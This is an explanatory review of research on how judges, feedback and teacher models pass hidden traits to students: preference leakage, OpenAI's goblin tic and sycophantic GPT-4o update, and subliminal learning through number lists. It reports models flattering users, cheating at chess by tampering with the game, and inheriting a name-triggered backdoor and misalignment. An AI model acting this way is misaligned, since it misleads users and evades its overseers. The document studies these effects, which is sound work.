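Magistrali and colleagues describe the judge's signal as one bit per sample, since a label only records which of two responses won. But the judge also chooses which two lists the student sees. It can pick an ordered pair from five lists in 5 × 4 = 20 ways, so each pair can carry up to log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits. A student fine-tuned only on the winning lists sees one list out of five, which can carry at most about 2.3 bits.

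The swapped condition supports a narrower version of the claim. Under DPO, the normal and swapped students train on the same pairs of lists and differ only in the labels. Any effect of the choice of lists alone applies to both students, so the gap of 13.34 for the cat comes from the labels, which carry one bit per pair. The gap would probably have been smaller if the judge had labelled random pairs, because the scores of two random lists differ by only about half as much as those of the best and worst of five.

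The labels have more than enough capacity to carry the judge's preference. Naming one of three animals takes less than two bits, and 30,000 labels provide 30,000 bits. The student picks up the preference only if the labels keep pushing it in a direction that also changes its answers about animals.

### Judges that state their choice

The main experiment needs the judge's log-probabilities for text it did not write, which many commercial models don't provide. It also subtracts a neutral judge's score, which ordinary labelling pipelines don't do. The researchers therefore tried a more realistic setup, in which they showed the judge two lists and asked which better reflected its "inner preferences". They asked twice, swapping the order of the lists, and averaged each list's probability of being chosen.

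When the judge's bias came only from its system prompt, the normal student favoured the target animal more than the swapped student did on 0% of questions for the cat, 12% for the lion and 34% for the panda. Students that didn't differ would score about 50%, so these results don't show the near-zero separation that the project page describes. At 0%, the swapped student favoured cats more on every question, so the labels did change the students, but in the wrong direction.

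A judge that had the preference from fine-tuning and also received the system prompt did better for the lion (84%) and the panda (62%), but the cat stayed at 2%. Since the cat was near zero with every judge of this kind, its labels probably carried some pattern unrelated to the judge's preference for cats. The results, which the researchers call preliminary, show that a judge's choices between meaningless lists can shift a student's preferences, but that the shift doesn't have to match the judge's bias.

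### Leaving the judge's other opinions in

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge's scores without subtracting those of a neutral judge. They trained students with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a student writes several answers to a prompt and is trained toward those that score above the group's average. The students had one to two billion parameters and wrote lists of numbers or invented words. Each list's score was the full log-probability that an animal-loving copy of the same model gave it.

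Most of such a score is unrelated to the animal. In this design, subtracting the effect of a neutral judge would remove 96% to 99.6% of the biased judge's effect. To isolate the part that depends on the animal, Kim and Choi trained each student twice from the same starting point, for example once with a sloth-loving judge and once with a lemur-loving one, and compared the results.

They tested 46 usable combinations of student, type of list, pair of animals and way of biasing the judge. In 17 of them, the student moved toward its judge's animal by more than chance would explain, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. The shifts were small, typically changing the odds of one animal's name over the other by about 7% between the two students. The researchers sampled actual answers in 12 combinations, and none showed a change that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

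Still, the transfer fairly clearly comes from the part of the score on which the two judges differed. When Kim and Choi removed only that part in two combinations, the transfer disappeared, although the students changed as much overall as before. That part made up a few per cent of the score's variance. This is closer to a diffuse signal than anything LLS selects, since each score mostly reflects the judge's other preferences and the trait emerges over many updates.

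Ordinary patterns in the judges' choices carried the trait. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal prompt tilted the judge toward larger or smaller numbers. Much of the number preference remained even when the judge was told that it hated the animal. The researchers retrained six combinations with different prompts, and transfer occurred in five when the prompt expressed love for the animal, three when it expressed hatred and two when it mentioned the animal neutrally. Some apparent transfer of a preference may therefore be an association with a word in the prompt.

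Judges built on another model still gave scores that reflected their preferred animal, but they favoured different lists. No combination with a judge from the other model family met the researchers' criterion for transfer, nor did any of the 16 combinations with larger, eight-billion-parameter judges. LLS also weakened between families, though it did not fail as completely.

Kim and Choi then gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of 12 combinations showed a reliable shift, four toward the judge's preference and two away from it. In the largest shift, a Qwen student described itself as harsher. But across all 12 combinations, the choices implied by the students' answer probabilities moved toward the judge's preference by at most one percentage point.

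### Preference leakage

In these experiments the researchers planted the bias. *Preference Leakage* examines a bias that arises from ordinary practice, when the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. It distinguishes three kinds of relatedness:

- The generator and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's output.
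- Both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the large models judge pairs of students on two standard sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. If WR(i, j) is the win rate of the student trained on model i's answers when model j is the judge, the preference leakage score is

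PLS(i, j) = ½ × { [WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i) }

where AVG(i, j) is the mean of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). Suppose each student wins 60% of comparisons before its own generator and 40% before the other model. Both terms are then (60 − 50) / 50, and the score is 20%.

For the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%. All the large scores involve Gemini, so the results could be largely due to how much Gemini's preferences differ from those of the other two.

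The effect was smaller when the judge and the generator were more distantly related. With Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the scores for inheritance were 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions of the test. The score was 8.9% for judges from the same series as the generators, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% for older relatives such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Leakage rose with the share of the generators' answers when the researchers mixed them with human-written data or answers from other models, and they found no threshold below which it vanished.

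In one of their comparisons, each large model chose between two responses to a prompt instead of writing answers, and students trained on those choices with DPO. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. A judge with no planted trait can thus pass on some of its preference through labels, but far less than by writing the answers.

### What the judges respond to

Magistrali and colleagues asked the student about its preferences, while the leakage score measures how the judge rates the student. A high score shows that the student's answers resemble the generator's in ways that a related judge rewards, not that the student has acquired a trait like a love of lions.

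Style and formatting explain much of that resemblance. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the GPT-4o and Gemini score, measured with a newer Gemini judge, fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The judges did about as well as chance or worse at recognising their own students' answers, yet a small classifier trained to tell three students apart was 82.4% accurate, where guessing would give 33%. So the text contained a visible signal that the judges missed, whereas the signal in the number lists has no connection in meaning to any animal.

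*Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied panels in which models judged one another's answers but never their own. In every model family tested, judges gave extra support to answers from other models in their family. The estimated bonus fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, after controlling for the probability each judge assigned to the text. Judges seem to favour writing that resembles what they would produce themselves, although this familiarity didn't explain the whole bonus.

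Developers who use related models to write the data, label the pairs and test the student model can mistake the models' shared preference for an improvement in the student. For this reason, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating a judge's agreement with a related model as independent verification.

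## Habits that deployed models learned from small biases in feedback

Two incidents at OpenAI show how biased feedback can affect a product with hundreds of millions of users. In both, part of the training reward favoured a habit nobody had asked for, and the company understood the problem only after release. The evidence on causes comes from OpenAI's own investigations, which nobody outside the company has replicated.

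### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

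The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis traced most of the goblin mentions to Nerdy, a personality that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt partly explains this, since it described a playful, enthusiastic mentor and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world. But mentions seemed to rise from one release to the next, so the company suspected that something in the training was also responsible.

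The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare how reward signals scored answers with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The model had written these answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

That percentage is the share of datasets that showed the bias (16 out of 21 would give it), so it shows that the bias was widespread but not how strong it was. OpenAI doesn't publish the average difference in score. It calls the rewards for creature metaphors "particularly high", but also describes them as one of many small incentives that shape a model.

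### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as training went on, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model in general. One would expect this if training mostly shifts a model's default state, as Aden-Ali and colleagues theorize, but OpenAI didn't test that explanation.

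OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a creature, so the model writes about creatures more often. Some of its answers are then used for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate given responses, and this strengthens the habit. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. On further investigation, it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI says such answers could also end up in preference data, but doesn't report finding any there.

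Some steps in this explanation are better supported than others. The company measured the reward's bias, the parallel rise with and without the prompt, and the creature words in the fine-tuning data. It doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward or without the creature examples, which would show how much each contributed. The best hint that reused answers mattered is that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly.

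OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, and the use of creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward signal and filtered out training data that contained those words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, banned mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

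The case only partly fits the idea of a diffuse signal. One "little goblin" in an answer looks harmless, so a person grading answers one by one would have little reason to object. But the word was easy to count, and the pattern was plain once OpenAI counted it. The bias also came through a reward and reused text, not through a fixed set of preference pairs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

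In a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, dated 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of a user also made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

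Changing the weights of two rewards can reverse the direction of training, even if the rewards themselves stay the same. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a frank one, while users' thumbs ratings score it 0.8 above. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.1 lower overall. If they make up 30%, it scores 0.1 higher. The real weights aren't public, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs ratings remains an inference.

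Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy, though some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions.

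The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it probably shared the new reward's bias.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It committed to giving more weight to hands-on testing and to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase before some releases. OpenAI's first account listed a choice of default personalities among the changes, the kind of feature that later led to the goblin habit.

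### Agreement with the user in preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured a preference for agreement in human feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from those features. This was an early example of a tool that describes what a preference dataset rewards.

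All else equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted preference, but truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

A 56% preference, six points above chance, can matter a good deal after optimisation. It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, so by the formula from the first section, with λ at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the favoured response by about 11. Real training is less simple because many features compete. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

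Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and that regression did not account for whether the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated valid user claims from invalid ones in HH-RLHF, votes by users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. For every example in which the user made a claim, a language model judged whether the claim was valid and how much each response agreed with it. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more than the other response, minus the share in which it agreed less.

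| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common outcome in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in about 59% of pairs in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. The bias in Community Alignment is about as small as the one in the first section's made-up example.

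The overall lean toward agreement is therefore real but small, and much of it is appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims more than agreement with valid facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people teach models to flatter them. They add that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward, which the first section called leakage.

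The researchers also tested whether a well-meant instruction to an AI judge can increase a model's inappropriate agreement. They trained a small Llama model with judges whose grading rubrics either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised these values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Rubrics for randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

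### From a lean in the labels to a change in the model

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether public reward models give higher scores to responses that endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each question containing such a belief, they generated 64 responses that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where endorsing responses had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

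Their theory also predicts when many mild examples outweigh a few strong ones. The reward will favour agreement if agreeing responses beat correcting ones in *average log-odds*, which isn't the same as winning most comparisons. Suppose there are ten equally likely pairs, each with one agreeing and one correcting response, and that 55% of people prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs but only 1% do in the tenth. The nine mild preferences contribute about 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total, and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the reward favours correction. This assumes that the reward model reproduces people's preferences exactly. In a typical dataset, each pair has a single binary label, so the strength of a preference shows only across many similar pairs.

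Much of a model's sycophancy is present before preference training begins, so preference data can't be the only cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Three of those increases were in OLMo 3 and none were in SmolLM3, so the effect seems to depend on the particular data and method.

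Different kinds of sycophancy may also have different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models that had only been pretrained already leaned toward an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and more so if that person was a professor. These models mostly kept their answer when the user merely objected, but every later version dropped a correct answer more readily than the pretrained model it came from.

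The two studies conflict on this point, since the pretrained models that Yang and colleagues tested gave up correct answers more often than their successors did. But the tests were quite different. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly elaborate rebuttals, while Yao and colleagues used a one-line objection and multiple-choice questions.

Even when a habit comes largely from supervised fine-tuning, feedback may still have contributed to it. Developers often use existing models to write the example answers, and those models may already have gone through preference training. The goblins apparently got into GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data this way. Flattery could spread the same way, though neither study shows that it did.

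### Length and formatting

Human preferences also lean toward longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length bias in the human choices it analysed, with too much variation for length alone to separate chosen responses from rejected ones.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two responses used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The paper also tested reward models trained on Skywork, using answers rewritten so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature. The models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version higher in 60.1%.

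Most of the difference between 65.5% and 89.5% probably comes from the rewritten pairs themselves rather than from amplification by the reward models, because people who judged those pairs favoured structure about as often as the models did. The evidence for amplification is stronger across all five features in the study, which also included jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The human figure is based on only 100 pairs per feature.

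A few conspicuous examples can also create a formatting bias. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reported that a reward model could become significantly biased when less than 1% of its data was biased. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) later ran a similar test, which started with a cleaned dataset and added pairs that marked a formatted response as better than its unformatted version. Pairs favouring bold text made up 0.7% of the data and pairs favouring lists 1.4%. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred bold responses 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%.

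These pairs are salient examples because a reader would see at once that the formatting decided the label. They are probably so effective because the bold and plain versions have the same wording, so the reward model can learn only from the format. The cleaned data also contained little to counteract them. Twenty salient pairs that also differed in accuracy and tone might have much less effect.

Correcting one bias can cause another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in the response. The answers became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, neither of which happened when they trained it without the penalty.

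They argue that unwanted features tend to be correlated, so if a developer removes the reward for one, training may reinforce another more strongly. They also prove that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another unwanted feature, and they recommend measuring several features in the retrained model's own answers. In the goblin case, that would mean looking for new tics as well as counting mentions of creatures. OpenAI doesn't report whether it did this after removing the reward.

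## Number lists that pass on a teacher's trait

A model can pick up another model's trait by training on thousands of lists of numbers. OpenAI found the goblins by counting a word, but these lists contain no words to count. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) demonstrated the effect, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data whose content has nothing to do with that trait. Here the teacher writes the lists and the student learns to imitate them, with no rejected responses, whereas in the experiments with biased judges, the student wrote the lists and the judge chose between them.

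### From an owl prompt to owl answers

Each run starts from one model, typically GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers turn a copy of it into the teacher with a system prompt saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then show the teacher lists of three to eight numbers below 1,000 and ask it to continue each list with up to ten more. A filter discards every answer that departs from a strict format, so the remaining answers contain no words. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reused this procedure.

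The researchers train the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining lists and then ask about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. They compare its answers with those of the original model and of a control student trained on lists that the original model wrote without a system prompt. The control is necessary because training on numbers could by itself change which animal a model names.

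*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that the students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, against 12% for the control. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports a gain of 48 percentage points for owls alone. This matches the gap between 12% and 60%, so the 60% may describe only the student whose teacher favoured owls, rather than an average over all the animals and trees.

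### Misalignment, code and reasoning

Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher they had fine-tuned on insecure code. Such fine-tuning can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists, but the student still produced harmful answers.

The researchers also tried data closer to what developers use. Students picked up a teacher's favourite animal from code the teacher had written. In another test, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that reached a correct answer and looked harmless. The student trained on this reasoning became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

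The reasoning experiment is more worrying for developers because they train models on other models' reasoning. But it is weaker evidence that the signal has no meaning, because a paragraph of reasoning can hold a faintly hostile attitude that a filter misses, while a list of numbers has much less room for one.

### Looking for the trait in the lists

Cloud and colleagues looked for overlooked references to the trait in three ways. They asked language models to classify the data, they placed examples in a model's context to see whether it would pick up the trait without training, and they read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. The model can learn the trait from the same lists in training, but a prompt usually holds far fewer examples than a training set, so a diffuse signal could be present and still have no visible effect in the context test.

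The order of the numbers matters too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal in Cloud and colleagues' data. Counting how often the teacher uses each number would therefore miss much of what the student learns from.

The best evidence that the lists contain no general reference to owls is that they usually don't affect a student based on a different model from the teacher. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5, and lists had no effect in most pairings of different GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. The *Nature* paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits the effect to base models that are the same "or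 behaviourally matched".

Dubiński and colleagues ran a similar check with a skill. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in a string of words, then removed anything about letters or spelling from its answers to unrelated instructions and trained students on the rest. A Qwen student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when they restricted the training of both models to the attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. It reached 80.9% when they trained it directly on letter counting, so it could learn the task.

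### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and the student start from the same weights, one small enough step toward the teacher's outputs does not move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the inputs are. The argument is short. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let L be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher takes one small step that lowers it:

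θ_T = θ₀ + εΔ_T, with Δ_T = −∇L(θ₀)

Here ε is the size of the step and Δ_T is its direction. For any input x, such as a request for numbers, let J be the table of derivatives of the model's outputs on x with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs on x then differ from the original model's by about εJΔ_T.

The student starts at θ₀ and takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step points in the direction

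Δ_S = Jᵀ(εJΔ_T) = εJᵀJΔ_T

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. To compare the two directions, take their inner product:

Δ_T · Δ_S = ε‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. The angle between the student's step Δ_S and the teacher's step Δ_T is therefore at most 90 degrees. Since Δ_T is the direction in which L falls fastest, a small step along Δ_S lowers L or leaves it about the same. This holds even if the input x never mentions the trait. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a more general form for models in which the teacher's trait and the outputs that the student copies come from separate final layers.

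The argument fails if the student and teacher start with different weights. Their tables of derivatives then differ, so the product of the two tables no longer gives a squared length and can be positive or negative.

The theorem guarantees the direction of the student's change but not its size. If JΔ_T is zero, the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on x, and the student learns nothing about the trait. Zhang and Chen came close to this case in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), using small convolutional image classifiers. They planted a fault in a teacher that hardly affected its outputs on unrelated images, and students that copied those outputs inherited almost none of the fault.

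### How far real fine-tuning departs from it

The owl experiment doesn't meet the theorem's first condition. Its teacher gets the trait from a system prompt, so its weights are the same as the student's and there is no Δ_T. Applying the theorem here requires a further argument that a prompt acts like a small change to the model, which Aden-Ali and colleagues' log-linear theory roughly provides. The theorem fits the misaligned teacher better because Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned it, although they used many steps and the theorem assumes one.

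The theorem also assumes that the student is trained to match the teacher's full output probabilities, while in the owl experiment it sees only the numbers the teacher wrote. Averaged over many samples, though, the training step on the written numbers equals the step on the full probabilities. Sampling therefore adds noise without changing the step's average direction, and the student needs more data to average the noise out.

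The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving toward the trait after its first step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tracked this in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student's step had a component toward the trait 78% of the time, but the average cosine between the step and the trait direction was only about 0.0075. Repeated over many steps, this small push was enough to transfer the trait, and removing it from each step stopped the transfer.

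A harder problem is that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the training method that transferred the trait in practice. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that, in tests on Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, the effect appeared reliably with LoRA and Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. Full fine-tuning didn't produce the effect at all. Plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, also failed, even though it fitted the training data about as well. Adam's rescaling can break the guarantee because the inner product above need not stay positive once each weight has its own step size.

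The trait can also depend on the setting in which the student learned it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes a Qwen student trained with the default Qwen system prompt. The student's preference weakened or disappeared when the researchers changed or removed that prompt before asking about animals. The theorem gives a good reason why a shared starting point helps, but it can't predict whether a given fine-tuning run will pass on a trait.

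### Backdoors and cheating

A one-line prompt could produce an animal preference. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether number lists can also pass on a conditional behaviour. They trained a teacher to answer in French if a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The students trained on about 90,000 number lists, which contained no names and no French. When a prompt contained a female name, the three students answered in French 23.5% of the time on average, with a range of 15.0% to 38.8%. They never answered in French when the prompt contained a male name or no name.

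The researchers chose these lists by scoring each candidate on how much more probable it was under the teacher than under the original model, then keeping the top half. As with LLS, this strengthens the average example. They also trained on soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, rather than just the token it wrote. A student trained only on the written numbers needed 4.5 million lists, and its French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. The comparison is imperfect because that run used a different kind of teacher and a smaller adapter, but one would expect to need far more data if sampling mainly adds noise.

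In another experiment, the trait was cheating at chess. The model played against a chess engine in a software environment where it could win only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. A steering vector, a direction added to the teacher's internal activations, made the teacher cheat in nearly every game. Students trained on 100,000 of its number lists, again with soft labels, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. The untrained model did so in 10.9%, and students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers in at most 7.3%. The rates are rough because each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher tried to cheat in at least half of theirs.

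### Vision-language models and the number of examples

If the small effects of individual lists add up, more lists should produce more of the trait. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, using models that take both images and text. They fine-tuned a teacher to pick one animal, such as the panda, whenever it chose between two pictures. A control teacher saw the same pairs but learned to pick that animal only half the time. Both teachers then counted coloured shapes in simple images and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count (25 to 49 for four shapes, for example). A separate student trained on each teacher's numbers and later had to choose one of six animal pictures.

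In the strongest case, with 8,000 training examples, the panda teacher's student chose the panda 40.4% of the time and the control student 30.5%, a gap of 9.92 points. With 512 examples the gap was 3.17 points, and it grew at every size in between. About sixteen times the data gave about three times the effect. Some levelling off is expected because similar examples overlap. In three other combinations of model and animal, however, the gap did not rise steadily with more data. Every student also made ten passes over its data, so a larger dataset meant more training steps too.

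Hatami and colleagues also measured how similar the two teachers' lists were, which gives a rare estimate of how faint such a signal can be. When one teacher preferred lions, the two sets of lists had the same number in 69% of positions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their number frequencies was 0.0047 bits, so a number drawn at random from either set provides, on average, 0.0047 of the one bit needed to tell which teacher wrote it.

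If the numbers are independent, a list of eight provides less than 0.04 bits, so someone using these frequencies to judge which teacher wrote a single list would be right about 60% of the time. All 64,000 numbers together provide about 300 bits, far more than enough to identify the teacher. This fits the definition of a diffuse signal, yet students of this model and animal chose lions 5 to 6 points more often than their controls. But an auditor would rarely have a matching set from a clean teacher, and couldn't tell from a difference in frequencies that the trait concerns lions. These averages also can't show whether a few of the numbers account for most of the effect.

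Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that the effect grew more nearly in proportion to the amount of training data. They trained students on number lists alone, then measured how far the students' internal representations of unrelated pictures had moved toward those of pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. A 100% shift would cover the full distance between, for instance, other animals and cats. The average shift for animals and colours was 0.81% with 10,000 lists and 5.44% with 100,000.

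They then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a cat student interpreting, one prompt for a "favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Colours and art styles hardly changed, even though the students had shifted internally.

Part of what a student picks up from its teacher is the topic rather than the attitude towards it. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on lists from teachers that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. With crimson, however, students named the colour as their favourite 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and only 3% if their teacher hated it. Kim and Choi saw something similar to the cat result with some of their animal-hating judges. A rise in owl answers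 is therefore weaker evidence of a transferred preference than it appears.

### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Gisler, He and Qiu asked whether the same thing happens with ordinary sentences when the teacher can't choose their content. They had another model write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as a statement about how microscopes work. A copy of GPT-4.1 nano, given a system prompt to love a particular animal, then paraphrased each sentence many times under strict instructions to preserve the meaning. The researchers kept only paraphrases that an AI judge scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness and that contained no words related to the animal. Each student trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases, and its control trained on 10,000 from a teacher with no system prompt.

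Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. For owls, the best-known case with number lists, it was 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. As in the experiments with biased judges, the statistical tests don't account for variation between training runs.

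In the second part, the teachers paraphrased insults to their own favourite animal, such as a claim that dolphins bully other sea creatures. The students still came to prefer the animal, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A second AI judge and then a manual check found that the teachers had softened or reversed the insult in only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases checked and 0.1% of the eagle ones.

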